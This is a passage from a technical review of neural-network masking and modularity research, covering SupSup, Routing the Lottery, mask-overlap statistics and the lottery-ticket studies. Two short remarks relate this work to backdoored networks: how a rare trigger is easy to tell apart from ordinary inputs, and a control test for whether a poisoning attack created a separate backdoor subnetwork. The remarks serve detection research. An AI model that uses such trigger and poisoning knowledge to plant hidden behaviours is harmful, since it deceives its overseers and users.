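When the user names the task, SupSup is nearly as accurate as separate networks. Wortsman and colleagues tested it on ImageNet, split into 100 tasks of ten classes each. SupSup classified 89.6% of images correctly using 195 MB, while separate networks reached 92.6% using over 10,000 MB. Sparser masks reduced SupSup's storage to 65.5 MB and its accuracy to 86.4%. On 20 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, SupSup's accuracy rose from 77.6% with 0.41 MB of storage to 89.6% with 2.49 MB.

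SupSup can also choose a mask when nobody names the task. It relies on entropy, which is low when a classifier strongly favours one answer. Probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 have an entropy of 0.57 bits, while three equal probabilities have 1.58. The right mask should usually give the more confident output. Running the network once with every mask would find it, but 2,500 tasks would need 2,500 runs. The faster method blends all k masks:

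p(α) = f(x; (α₁m₁ + … + αₖmₖ) ⊙ w)

1. Set every coefficient αᵢ to 1/k and run the network once on the input.
2. Calculate the entropy H of the output p(α).
3. Calculate ∂H/∂αᵢ, the rate at which the entropy changes as mask i gets more influence. One backward pass gives this for all the masks.
4. Choose the mask whose coefficient lowers the entropy fastest, and run the network again with that mask alone.

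A slower version discards the less promising half of the masks after each pass, which takes about 12 rounds for 2,500 tasks.

The method works much better when the network has spare outputs that match no class. Training each mask lowers these outputs on images from its own task, so giving the right mask more influence reduces them, while giving an unrelated mask more influence on average does not. In a test with 250 tasks of ten classes each, accuracy was 57.0% with 25 outputs and 95.7% with 200.

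The largest test used 2,500 versions of MNIST, each with the pixels rearranged in its own fixed order. SupSup inferred the task from a single image and averaged 93.4% accuracy, against 94.7% for separately trained networks. In another version, SupSup received no task labels, even during training, and created a new mask whenever no existing one stood out as a match. Accuracy was again about 93.4% after 2,000 tasks, and fell to 92.5% at 2,500, when SupSup reached its mask limit.

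SupSup stores nearly everything it has learned about these 2,500 tasks in the masks rather than in the small network's weights. The network has about 315,000 weights, so at one bit per weight the masks take 788 million bits, or 98.5 MB. That is 78 times the 1.3 MB that the weights would take at 32 bits each, and the weights don't need to be stored because they can be regenerated from the seed.

SupSup needs a thirty-second of the storage of separate dense networks, but its advantage over separate pruned networks may be small. Frankle and Carbin pruned a LeNet to 3.6% of its weights, and it still matched the full network on MNIST. Storing the roughly 9,600 remaining weights at 32 bits each, along with their positions, takes about 366,000 bits, not much more than the 315,000 bits of one SupSup mask. At 16 bits per weight, the pruned network would be smaller than the mask. The comparison also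 holds when the pixels are rearranged, because the structure of a fully connected network does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

The tasks also contain less new information than you might expect from their number. Anyone who knew how a task's pixels were shuffled could restore the original order and reuse one MNIST classifier, and recording an order of 784 pixels takes only about 6,400 bits.

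Wortsman and colleagues also tried storing the masks in a Hopfield network, an associative memory of fixed size. It recovered the masks for five tasks of two digits each, with an average accuracy of 97.4%. But the memory's size grows with the square of the mask's length, so they had to mask whole units instead of individual weights.

### Choosing a mask when the task is unknown

Inferring the task is much harder with natural photographs. Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, divided CIFAR-100 into ten tasks of ten classes each. SupSup classified 87.9% of images correctly when given the task, and 44.6% without it, when they ran every mask and took the class with the highest output.

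They explain the gap by splitting the prediction into two factors:

P(class) = P(class, given the task) × P(task)

SupSup's accuracy was 44.6% with the task unknown and 87.9% with it given. If errors in choosing the task and in classifying within it are independent, SupSup picked the right task only about 51% of the time (44.6 ÷ 87.9 ≈ 0.51). Kim and colleagues also prove that the task is chosen well if and only if each subnetwork is good at detecting inputs unlike its own training data. Ordinary training does not teach this, because each subnetwork gets data from only one task. When they trained the subnetworks with CSI, a method that uses rotated images as examples of unfamiliar data, accuracy rose to 65.1% with the task unknown and 93.0% with it given.

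SupSup's entropy method did even worse on single photographs. With CIFAR-10 split into five pairs of classes, it reached 50.2% accuracy, compared with 62.6% for taking the highest output and 96.6% when the user named the task. Wortsman and colleagues had warned that task inference fails when the network is overconfident under the wrong mask.

A network with a backdoor also receives no task label, and its output has to depend on whether the trigger is present. But the attacker can choose a trigger that almost never occurs in ordinary inputs, which makes inputs with and without the trigger far easier to tell apart than two groups of photographs.

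### Routing the Lottery

PackNet and SupSup protect a task by never changing the weights it uses. Stefański, Presta and Byra (2026), in *Routing the Lottery*, give up that protection and let several masks share weights that are still training:

1. Divide the training data into groups, such as classes, clusters of related classes or recording environments.
2. Find a mask for each group by iterative magnitude pruning on that group's data alone, with the same starting weights w₀ for every group.
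3. Fix the masks and train the shared weights on one batch from each group in turn. A batch from group k changes only the weights that mask k keeps.

The update in the last step is w ← w − η(∇Lₖ ⊙ mₖ), where ∇Lₖ is the gradient of group k's error and η is the step size. If three masks keep a weight, three groups train it, and their updates may move it in different directions.

Stefański and colleagues compared this approach with a single mask for all the data and with a separate pruned network for each group. Their two image tests used a small classifier with about 126,000 prunable weights. They gave each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes its own mask and divided the CIFAR-100 classes into eight clusters by the meaning of their names. A third test used a different network to remove background noise from speech, with masks for indoor, outdoor and transport noise.

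The image scores are balanced accuracy, which averages the share of a group's images that the network accepts and the share of other images that it rejects. The speech scores are the improvement in signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels.

| Test | Sparsity | Routing the Lottery | Single mask | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 0.781 | 0.711 | 0.712 |
| | 50% | 0.778 | 0.711 | 0.710 |
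| | 75% | 0.772 | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| CIFAR-100 | 25% | 0.765 | 0.722 | 0.712 |
| | 50% | 0.751 | 0.707 | 0.700 |
| | 75% | 0.759 | 0.742 | 0.744 |
| Speech | 25% | 7.248 dB | 6.885 dB | 5.295 dB |
| | 50% | 7.178 dB | 6.970 dB | 5.775 dB |
| | 75% | 6.992 dB | 6.967 dB | 5.899 dB |

Routing the Lottery scored highest in every row, but its lead in speech at 75% sparsity is negligible, and it had more weights there than the single mask (12,300 against 9,300). The result at 50% is more convincing because Routing the Lottery, with 22,800 weights, beat the single mask at every sparsity, including the one that left the single mask 28,000 weights.

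The weight counts also indicate that the classes share most of their weights. On CIFAR-10 at 75% sparsity, Routing the Lottery used 38,000 weights in total, compared with 31,000 for the single mask and 314,000 for the ten separate models. Each of its ten masks keeps about 31,500 weights. If the total counts every weight that at least one mask keeps, any two masks must share at least 25,000. Ten random masks of that size would cover about 119,000 weights in total.

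The count excludes the masks, but they take little storage here because they are so similar. Recording which of the 38,000 weights each class uses takes at most about 250,000 bits, the same as storing 7,800 weights at 32 bits each.

### Whether the label gives away the answer

The paper gives each CIFAR-10 class its own mask. Its algorithm trains each subnetwork only on its own class and selects the mask by an image's true label. This would make a classification test meaningless, because selecting the "cat" mask already gives the answer. The appendix, however, describes the subnetworks as yes-or-no classifiers trained on balanced batches, so the "cat" subnetwork also sees images of other classes and learns to reject them.

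The scores fit the yes-or-no version. At 25% sparsity, the subnetworks accepted 82.1% of images from their own class. Their balanced accuracy of 0.781 implies that they also wrongly accepted about 26% of other images. Since one test image in ten belongs to a given class, about 26% of the accepted images should belong to the right class, close to the 28.2% that Stefański and colleagues report. The subnetworks would probably not have accepted so many wrong images if the label were leaking.

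But the result is not ten-way classification either, because at those rates an average of 2.3 of the nine other subnetworks wrongly accept each image, and something still has to choose among the subnetworks that accept it. The published scores do not include the accuracy of that choice, and SupSup lost about half its accuracy on CIFAR-100 at this step.

The comparison with the single mask also favours Routing the Lottery. The single-mask network appears to be an ordinary ten-way classifier that is right 48.0% of the time. With its mistakes spread over the nine wrong classes, its false acceptance rate is 5.8% and its balanced accuracy is 0.711, which matches the reported score. Such a classifier accepts only one class per image, which keeps its recall low. Accepting its two or three highest-scoring classes might raise the score without changing any weights.

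The separate models are a fairer comparison because they are also yes-or-no classifiers. The advantage over them shrinks from 0.069 at 25% sparsity to 0.012 at 75%. The CIFAR-100 scores for the single mask are harder to interpret. At 25% sparsity, the network accepted 42% of the images it should have. On the usual definition, that limits balanced accuracy to 0.71, but the reported figure is 0.722.

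Speech does not have this problem, because knowing that a recording comes from a train does not reveal the words. The single-mask network still lacks information about where the recording comes from, but the separate models have it and perform worst, so the benefit seems to come from combining specialised masks with shared training.

In the best-controlled test, a network reproduces a photograph by predicting the colour at each position, with a separate mask for each region, such as sky or trees. The comparison network has a single mask but also receives the region as an input, so extra information about the region cannot explain the difference in scores. At 50% sparsity, Routing the Lottery scored 17.25 dB with 36,500 weights, while the single mask scored 14.72 dB with 27,000 weights and 15.94 dB with 40,500 (higher is more accurate).

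### Subnetwork collapse

Stefański and colleagues found that specialised subnetworks fail abruptly when pruning goes too far. They call this subnetwork collapse and track it with mask overlap, also known as the Jaccard similarity:

J(mᵢ, mⱼ) = (weights kept by both masks) / (weights kept by either mask)

In the six-weight network, the mask (1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1) keeps four weights and the mask (1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0) keeps two of those four, so their overlap is 2/4 = 0.5. The overlap between the two masks that each isolate one input is zero.

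For most CIFAR-10 classes, accuracy held up until 70–80% sparsity. Beyond that point, the average overlap between masks rose sharply and accuracy fell. Stefański and colleagues conclude that the subnetworks lose the weights that made them different. They suggest using overlap as a warning sign, since measuring it requires no labelled data and it rose before accuracy fell or at the same time.

Random masks would overlap less as sparsity increases, so a rise in overlap at high sparsity is notable. Two random masks of density q have an expected overlap of about q/(2 − q), which is 0.33 at 50% sparsity, 0.14 at 75% and 0.05 at 90%. However, the rise does not show that overlap causes the failure, because removing too many weights could cause both. The pruning schedule may also contribute, since each step removes 4,096 weights, which is about 3% of the classifier at the start but a third of what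 remains at 90% sparsity.

The photograph test gives conflicting evidence. One part of the paper's appendix says overlap falls towards zero as picture quality collapses, and the next says it rises. At 50% sparsity, the regions the network reproduced best had the masks that overlapped most with the others. High overlap can therefore indicate useful sharing, so a warning system would need to be calibrated to the level that is normal for the task.

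### Similar, unrelated and numerous tasks

Similar tasks benefit from shared weights. In PackNet, each new task can use all the weights trained for earlier tasks but cannot change them. SupSup has no trained weights to share, but starting each new mask from the average of earlier ones raised its best accuracy on the 20 CIFAR-100 tasks from 89.6% to 91.7%. Similarity also makes the right mask harder to identify. Wortsman and colleagues tested this with 36 rotations of MNIST, ten degrees apart. They inferred the task from a batch of 128 images, using the slower halving method, and reached 96.1% accuracy.

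In Routing the Lottery, CIFAR-10 masks overlapped more in early layers, which respond to edges and textures, than in deep ones, with averages of about 0.86 and 0.31. In deep layers, masks for related animals overlapped slightly more (0.33 to 0.36) than masks for unrelated classes (0.27 to 0.31).

For unrelated tasks, SupSup offers the simplest guarantee that no task can affect another, and the masks are easier to tell apart. PackNet also protects old tasks, but each new task is trained alongside frozen weights that may not suit it, so Mallya and Lazebnik advise adding the hardest or least related task first. Routing the Lottery does not protect tasks from one another in this way. Its experiments divide up a single dataset or job, so they do not show how it would handle unrelated tasks competing for the same weights.

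In *Forget-free Continual Learning with Soft-Winning SubNetworks*, Kang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) compared PackNet and SupSup with their own design, Winning SubNetworks, which learns a mask and weights together for each task. The mask can select just the useful weights from earlier tasks, and training changes only weights that no earlier task has used. *Exclusive Supermask Subnetwork Training for Continual Learning* (2022) describes a similar method that first learns a supermask, then trains only the selected weights that earlier tasks haven't used.

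| Tasks | PackNet | SupSup | Winning SubNetworks, best density | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rearrangements of MNIST | 96.4% | 96.3% | 96.4% | 97.4% |
| 5 different image datasets | 92.8% | 93.3% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| 100 sets of handwritten characters | 30.7% | 58.1% | 87.3% | 82.1% |

The designs perform about equally well with five or ten tasks, even when the tasks come from different datasets. With 100 tasks, PackNet does very badly. Kang and colleagues attribute this to the way designs like PackNet make each task reuse all earlier weights, but later tasks also have few free weights left, and this comparison cannot separate the two causes. SupSup never runs out of weights, so its lower score must have another cause, perhaps that random weights in a small network are a poor starting point. Winning SubNetworks does better than separate networks, which suggests that the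 character sets have a lot in common and that choosing which weights to reuse matters.

Storage also grows with the number of tasks. For the 100 character sets, Kang and colleagues put it at 399% of the original network for PackNet, 407% for SupSup and 80% for Winning SubNetworks, which compresses its masks. A hundred uncompressed masks alone take 100 bits per weight, or 313% of the space of 32-bit weights. The PackNet figure seems to include all of that space, although recording which of the 100 tasks claimed each weight takes only 7 bits per weight, or 22%.

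## Whether ordinary training produces separate subnetworks

PackNet, SupSup and Routing the Lottery keep tasks apart by giving each task its own mask. Ordinary training assigns no masks, so any example can change any weight. A network may still end up using different weights for different tasks, in which case someone could remove one behaviour without damaging the rest. Almost all the evidence comes from small networks, where different functions often use partly different weights. How much these weights overlap seems to depend less on how different the functions are than on where their inputs and outputs are and how much spare capacity the network has.

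### How to test for separation

A mask that isolates one task should pass two tests. The weights it keeps should be enough to perform the task, and removing those weights from the full network should damage only that task. The second test matters more for removing a behaviour, because a mask can pass the first while including weights that every task needs. For example, a mask that keeps the whole network always passes the first test.

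Researchers also measure how much the masks for two tasks overlap, but even random masks overlap somewhat. Suppose a network has a million weights and two random masks each keep 100,000 of them, a density of 10%. Each weight in one mask has a 10% chance of being in the other, so the masks share about 10,000 weights. Together they cover about 100,000 + 100,000 − 10,000 = 190,000 weights, so the expected overlap is 10,000/190,000, or about 5%. For any density q, the expected overlap is about q/(2 − q), the chance level used earlier for Routing the Lottery.

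Some studies instead divide the shared weights by the size of one mask, which gives a different chance level.

| Density of both masks | Chance overlap (shared ÷ kept by either) | Chance share of one mask |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 50% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 1% |

The overlap between random masks varies little in a large network. In the example, the expected overlap is 10,000 weights with a standard deviation of only about 90, so an overlap of 11,000 would be clear evidence that the masks are related. In a layer of 400 weights, however, two random masks of 10% density share four weights on average and could easily share two or six by chance.

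These chance levels assume that every layer is pruned equally. Suppose two masks each keep 1% of a network's weights, all in the same layer, which holds a tenth of the network's weights. Each mask then keeps 10% of that layer, so the chance overlap is 5.3% instead of 0.5%. Two tasks can appear to share ten times as many weights as chance predicts simply because the pruning method favours the same layer for both.

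### Learning a mask for one function

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, applied these tests to networks trained in the ordinary way. They trained each network on a whole problem, froze its weights, and searched for a small set of weights that could still perform one part of the problem:

1. Give each weight i a score lᵢ, and keep the weight with probability 1/(1 + e^(−lᵢ)). All the probabilities start at 0.9.
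2. Draw several random masks from these probabilities, usually four to eight, and run the masked network on examples of the chosen function only.
3. Adjust the scores to reduce the network's error plus a penalty, α · Σ lᵢ, which pushes every score down.
4. Repeat for thousands of steps, then keep the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

A weight tends to stay in the mask only if removing it would impair the function more than it would reduce the penalty. A choice between zero and one has no gradient, so step 3 uses the gradient of a smooth approximation. The mask itself stays binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and change what the network computes.

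If the penalty strength, α, is too low, the mask keeps weights that the function does not need, and two functions appear to share more weights than they do. If α is too high, the mask loses weights that the function needs. Csordás and colleagues chose α by training a mask on the whole problem, raising the penalty until accuracy began to fall and then lowering it slightly. Mask training gave consistent results: when they ran it twice for the same pair of CIFAR-10 classes in the same trained network, the two masks overlapped by 93% on average.

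### Addition, multiplication and a second addition

Csordás and colleagues first trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, keeping only the last two digits of the answer. Both operations used the same input and output units, and an extra input selected the operation. They tested a five-layer feedforward network, which passes its input through each layer once, and an LSTM, a recurrent network that processes its input over several steps.

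In another problem, the networks received four numbers, a, b, c and d, and had to output both a + b and c + d. Each sum had its own input and output units, but a network could have learned addition once and used the same weights for both.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers on task A and then on task B. Before masking, every network scored about 100% on both.

| Network | Task A | Task B | Keep only A's weights | Remove A's weights | Remove B's weights |
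|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition | Multiplication | 100 / 0 | 13 / 69 | 20 / 17 |
| LSTM | Addition | Multiplication | 100 / 3 | 2 / 6 | 1 / 2 |
| Feedforward | a + b | c + d | 100 / 1 | 20 / 94 | 92 / 21 |
| LSTM | a + b | c + d | 100 / 1 | 2 / 100 | 99 / 2 |

Addition and multiplication are only partly separate. A mask for addition kept addition intact and eliminated multiplication, so the two operations do not use identical weights. But removing the multiplication weights left the feedforward network with 20% accuracy on addition, and in the LSTM, removing the weights for either operation destroyed both. The masks shared more weights in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them, perhaps because those layers also help select the operation.

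The raw overlap would have been misleading here because multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition. Even if multiplication had used all of addition's weights, the overlap would have been only 1/3.8, or 26%. Csordás and colleagues therefore also divided the number of shared weights by the size of the smaller mask, and relied mainly on accuracy.

The two networks also failed differently on multiplication when they had only the addition weights. The feedforward network usually added the numbers instead. The LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product, which suggests that its two operations were more entangled.

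The two sums separated much better, even though they are the same operation. Removing the weights for a + b from the LSTM left accuracy on c + d at 100%, so the network had learned addition twice. Presenting the pairs one after the other, so that the LSTM did not need to compute both sums at once, made no noticeable difference.

Each sum has its own inputs and outputs, so the two sums cannot share weights in the first and last layers, which guarantees some separation. To test whether the hidden layers were also separate, Csordás and colleagues removed only the hidden weights for a + b and kept all the input and output weights that the full problem needed. The LSTM then scored 97% on c + d and 16% on a + b. The feedforward network scored 62% on c + d and 7% on a + b, so its hidden layers were less cleanly divided.

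They also checked that the method could detect sharing. After training the feedforward network, they copied the input and output weights for one sum onto the units for the other, so that the hidden layers' input no longer distinguished the two sums. The mask search then found almost complete sharing in the hidden layers.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks fail to reuse weights because routing is hard to learn. To share one adder, a network would have to convert both pairs of numbers into the same internal format, send them to the same place and return each result to the right output. It would have to do this with ordinary weights, which also transform the data they carry. Learning addition a second time may be easier when there are plenty of unused weights.

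### Spare copies and limited room

In another experiment, Csordás and colleagues again removed the hidden weights for one sum, but this time left the input and output layers completely unmasked. Accuracy was around 90% on both sums, including the one whose hidden weights were gone. The networks apparently contained several sets of hidden weights that could compute the sum, connected through input and output weights that the masks normally discard. They could not fully explain this result.

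If a network contains several subnetworks that can each perform the same task, a mask search that rewards small masks may find only one of them. Removing that subnetwork might leave the behaviour almost intact, even though the subnetwork performs the task perfectly when tested alone.

Csordás and colleagues found that networks too small to fit their data tended to share more weights between functions, and that the amount of sharing changed with network size even among networks that could all solve the arithmetic problem. They warn that using too small a network can lead to false conclusions about why functions share weights.

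The same effect appeared in a test on rearranged MNIST digits, where a network filled up as it learned eleven versions in sequence. The weights used for earlier versions stayed frozen. The first layer started afresh each time, so it could undo the new pixel order and allow the later layers to be reused entirely. Yet each version shared less than 20% of its weights with earlier ones until free weights ran out. The small output layer filled up first and was the first to share heavily. Freezing makes this test more like the designs in the previous section than like ordinary training, but it shows that a network may not reuse suitable weights even when they are available.

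Csordás and colleagues could make the later layers share more by starting each search with a strong preference for previously used weights (a probability of 0.88, against 0.27 for unused ones). That requires knowing in advance which weights are worth reusing.

### Image classes and combinations of commands

We might expect a network to use mostly the same weights for different classes of photographs, since edges and textures are useful for all of them. Csordás and colleagues looked for weights that serve only one class by training one mask on all ten CIFAR-10 classes and another on nine of them. For the nine-class mask, they reused the output layer's mask from the ten-class search, so the missing class kept its output connections.

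In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40–60%, while the other classes lost little. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, it fell by close to 100%. Without the weights for aeroplanes, the small network labelled aeroplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Removing the weights for cats improved accuracy on dogs, and vice versa.

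These falls may overstate the separation. When a mask is trained on nine classes, with no aeroplanes in the data, every "aeroplane" answer is wrong. Training therefore favours removing weights that support that answer, as well as weights the nine classes do not need. The arithmetic experiments are less open to this objection, because the mask search selected weights that could perform one sum and did not reward the remaining weights for performing the other.

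The small network was trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some units at each training step. When it was trained without dropout, removing the weights specific to one class did less damage, so the network seemed to depend less on them.

Csordás and colleagues then used the SCAN dataset to test whether networks reuse a rule in new combinations. In SCAN, a network must translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions such as "JUMP JUMP". They trained an LSTM and a transformer on all kinds of commands, then trained masks on data in which "jump" appeared only by itself while other commands appeared in combinations. Accuracy fell sharply on the combinations missing from the mask's training data. If the network had a general rule for "twice", the mask should have kept it and the subnetwork should still have handled "jump twice". Mask training had also removed nearly half of the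 LSTM's output weights for the action "jump".

The same thing happened with a transformer on five kinds of school mathematics, including sorting and differentiation. Masks trained on easy questions did worse on hard ones, although the same rules apply to both. The exact size of the drop means little because the hard set also contains some easy questions.

These results suggest that subnetworks may not correspond to tasks as a person would describe them. One rule can depend on different weights in different combinations, so a mask learned from a narrow sample of a behaviour may miss weights that other instances of it depend on.

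### Networks wired in two halves

Building a network from separate parts does not guarantee that the parts do separate jobs. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, connected two recurrent networks of 100 neurons each and gave each its own MNIST digit. The combined network had to return the first digit if exactly one of the two was odd, and the second otherwise. Each half could specialise in recognising its own digit and send the other only that digit's parity.

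They varied the number of connections between the halves from one to 10,000 in each direction and measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a small output layer to see which digit each half could identify, measured how each half's activity changed with each digit, and learned masks to see which half held the weights for recognising a digit. The first two measures began to rise only below about 100 connections, or 1% of the maximum. The mask measure rose more gradually, with most of the increase below about 11%.

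Two halves that look separate in a wiring diagram can still each process both digits. A single bit would have been enough to solve the task, but the network learned to use the extra connections when they were available.

### Overlap between separately found tickets

Studies of winning tickets usually train a new network for each mask instead of learning several masks for one trained network. This makes their overlap figures harder to interpret, because even the same task can produce very different tickets.

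In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) trained networks from five sets of initial weights, five times per set with different random batches of data, and pruned each run separately. When the masks kept half the weights of a small Fashion-MNIST network, two masks from the same initial weights shared about 50% of their weights in most layers, which is the overlap expected by chance. The overlap was slightly higher in the first layer, between 40% and 65%. Sparser masks also overlapped about as much as expected by chance, apart from the wider scatter that is normal in small layers.

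The number of weights that appeared in all five masks, or in none, was about what random selection would produce, so the tickets did not consistently include or exclude particular weights either. Grosse and Backes conclude that a set of initial weights contains many possible tickets, and that the randomness of training determines which one emerges.

Fixing part of the randomness in training raised overlap well above chance. On Fashion-MNIST, where chance overlap was estimated at about 10%, masks shared 30–60% of their weights in the second layer and around 30% in the third. Even masks for different datasets then shared 7.5–15% of their weights in the fourth layer, compared with about 5% by chance. Two tasks can therefore appear to share weights partly because their training runs had some of the same randomness.

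If two runs on the same task produce masks that overlap no more than random ones, as in the chance-level result, then similarly low overlap between masks for different tasks is not evidence that the tasks need different weights. A fair test would compare the overlap between tasks with the overlap between repeated runs of one task.

*Bespoke vs. Prêt-à-Porter Lottery Tickets* (Paganini and Forde, 2020) compared tickets across seven image datasets and four architectures, starting each architecture from the same initial weights. The masks mostly differed between datasets, even between similar ones such as CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. But at about 99% sparsity, LeNet masks shared 6–10% of their remaining weights, compared with 1% or less expected by chance. Paganini and Forde interpret these shared weights as a common core.

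The core may be smaller than that comparison suggests. All of the network's weights were ranked together, so some layers could lose far more than others. If they did, chance alone would produce more overlap, as in the earlier example, and a baseline that assumes 1% density in every layer would be too low.

One ticket consisted of the weights that five tasks had in common. After two rounds of pruning, each task's LeNet mask kept 64% of the weights. Five random masks of that density would share about 11% of the weights (0.64⁵), and the real masks shared about 15%. The excess is modest, but the shared subnetwork trained about as well as ordinary tickets of similar sparsity.

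Although the masks differed, a ticket found on one dataset generally remained competitive when Paganini and Forde retrained it on another. Different tasks can evidently use the same weights when restricted to them, even if separate searches would have chosen different ones.

### High overlap before training

Sun, Hassani and colleagues (2022), in *DiSparse*, found much more agreement between tasks. They studied networks in which several visual tasks, such as labelling the objects in a scene and estimating distances, share most of their layers. Before any training, they scored every shared weight separately for each task and kept the highest-scoring weights. The masks for different tasks were very similar on all three datasets, one of which had five tasks.

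The scoring method probably explains much of the similarity. The score measures how quickly a task's error changes as a weight begins to be masked out. For a single connection and a single example, its size is the product of the weight, the activity that reaches it, and the effect on the task's error of changing the unit it feeds. All the tasks use the same images and the same untrained weights, so only the last factor depends on the task.

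Agreement at this stage cannot show where training will later put each function. The abrupt drop in similarity at one layer (18, 26 or 28, depending on the dataset) may still be informative. Sun and colleagues suggest that networks should stop sharing weights between tasks at that layer.

Their pruning results are weak evidence that the tasks need some different weights. Their method kept a shared weight if any task ranked it highly, whereas SNIP scores weights on the combined error. Neither method used trained weights. At 90% sparsity, their method scored 26.5 for object labelling on indoor scenes, compared with 23.8 for SNIP, but did slightly worse on street scenes, with 38.2 compared with 38.5.

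Christopherson and colleagues also report that similar tasks have similar masks. They learned supermasks for several medical image datasets on the same random network. The mask for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound overlapped more with the mask for classifying skin lesions than with the mask for identifying retinal disease. The experiment is small, appears in an appendix they call speculative, and compares the other tasks with only one reference task. It is also debatable whether an ultrasound scan has more in common with a photograph of skin than with a retinal scan. Their chance level of 50% is the share of one mask's weights that also appear in the other, which corresponds to 33% of all the weights in the two masks combined.

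### Why the overlap figures disagree

The studies compare masks from very different situations:

| Study | What the masks have in common | When the search scores the weights | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csordás and colleagues | Same task, same trained network | After training | 93% overlap |
| Grosse and Backes | Same task and initial weights, separate training | After training | About chance |
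| Paganini and Forde | Same initial weights, different tasks | After training, in each of many rounds | Low, but 6–10% shared at 99% sparsity |
| Sun and colleagues | Same untrained network and images, different tasks | Before training | High |
| Christopherson and colleagues | Same random network, different tasks | Weights never trained | Higher for tasks judged similar |

The largest contrast is between masks chosen before training and masks chosen after it. Before training, the tasks share the same starting weights, so scores based on those weights tend to agree across tasks. Each training run then changes the weights differently, and masks based on the weights' final size reflect those differences. Even two runs on the same task can diverge enough that their masks look unrelated.

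The pruning rule also affects which subnetwork is found. Paganini and Forde applied several rules to the same network and task and obtained subnetworks that performed similarly but had little or no overlap. The rules differed in whether they removed individual weights or whole units, and in whether they compared weights across the network or one layer at a time. Different pruning rules can therefore produce masks for the same task that are as dissimilar as masks for different tasks.

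Mask density affects both how much masks overlap and how to interpret that overlap. At 50% density, random masks overlap by a third, which makes a small common core hard to detect. At 1%, an overlap of a few percent can be many times the chance level but still leaves most of each mask distinct. Masks accurately described as "largely dissimilar" can therefore still overlap more than chance predicts.

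The masks of Csordás and colleagues are the most relevant evidence on whether one trained network keeps its functions separate, because they all come from the same final weights and the removal tests measure what those weights do. The ticket studies mainly show which weights a network could have used after a different training run.

### Whether the search creates the function

Supermasks show that a mask search can find a subnetwork that performs a task even in an untrained network. Finding one in a trained network therefore does not prove that the original network performed the task that way, because the search may have assembled the function from useful pieces.

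A direct control is to run the same search on a trained network and a random one. Béna and Goodman did this with masks that kept 5% of their network's weights. They report that the masks performed substantially better on trained networks, and took this as confirmation that masks can measure specialisation, but they do not say how large the difference was. If masks scored, for example, 60% on a random network and 95% on a trained one, much of the performance could still come from the search.

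Retraining other parts of a network can create the same problem. Béna and Goodman originally planned to measure specialisation by retraining the output layer of each half. But retraining gave excellent accuracy even when the recurrent weights were random, because the neurons' activity still carried so much information about the image. To prevent this, they forced the information through a layer of only five neurons before the output.

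Csordás and colleagues used a different check, applying a learned mask to roughly half of a network's layers and leaving the others unchanged. If the search had built a new computation, the masked layers should no longer work with the unmasked ones. In almost every case, accuracy fell only slightly. The exception was a large feedforward network on the two-sum problem, where accuracy fell further when they masked the early layers. A smaller version of the same network did not show this drop. They suspect that the large network combined several redundant routes and that masking half the layers cut some of them in two.

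They also give reasons to expect fewer false discoveries in trained networks. Training has already tuned the weights to the task, and the mask search uses examples that the full network handles correctly, so the easiest way for the search to succeed is to select the existing function. This argument is plausible, and the half-masked networks support it, but a comparison with random weights is still needed.

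When it works, the removal test offers better protection than either. In the two-sum problem, removing the weights for a + b eliminated that sum and barely affected the other. The search had not optimised the remaining weights for this result, so it is difficult to explain unless the original network kept the two sums largely apart. For a backdoor, a useful control would be to run the same search on a network trained without the trigger. If a mask can produce the attacker's answer there too, finding one in the poisoned network is little evidence that training created a separate backdoor subnetwork.

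### Functions spread over combinations of weights

Masks can also miss separation that does exist. In the six-weight network, each response had its own weights, but a network can keep two functions apart without doing this. Take a layer that multiplies its two inputs by the matrix

W = [3 1; 1 3]

where the semicolon separates the rows. On the input (1, 1), the layer outputs (4, 4), and on (1, −1) it outputs (2, −2). The matrix is also the sum of two simpler ones:

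[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1]

The matrix of twos produces the entire response to (1, 1) and gives zero for (1, −1). The other matrix does the reverse, so subtracting it from W removes the response to (1, −1) and leaves the response to (1, 1) unchanged.

A mask can remove the response to (1, −1) only by deleting all four weights, which also destroys the other response. On this input, the top row computes 3 − 1, and deleting weights makes that zero only if both are deleted. The same is true of the bottom row. A removal test based on masks would therefore make the functions look inseparable, even though they are separate along different combinations of weights.

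In *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, Bebchuk and Shavit (2026) studied a case where these combinations can be read directly. They trained networks with 16 or 32 hidden neurons to evaluate logical formulas, after a matrix C₀ had mixed the input variables. The hidden weights W₁ showed no obvious pattern, but multiplying them by C₀ undid the mixing and revealed which neurons detected which parts of the formula.

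Each entry of the product W₁C₀ sums contributions from a whole row of W₁, so deleting one weight changes many entries. In one example, keeping only the largest 25% of the trained hidden weights lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 72.5%. When Bebchuk and Shavit reset those weights to their initial values and retrained them, accuracy returned to 96.3%, but some of the same features appeared on different neurons.

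Bebchuk and Shavit conclude that a winning ticket preserves a set of possible locations for features, from which training can rebuild the computation. They stress that they have shown this only for small networks that compute logical formulas. Their conclusion might also explain why Grosse and Backes found no more overlap than chance between tickets for the same task, since two networks can learn similar features and still have different masks.

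### Parameter decomposition

Parameter decomposition looks for the useful combinations directly. Instead of sorting individual weights into groups, it writes the full list of weights as a sum of components, as in the matrix example. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, look for components with four properties:

- The components add up to the network's weights.
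- Each input needs as few of them as possible.
- Removing any combination of the components that an input does not need leaves the output almost unchanged.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

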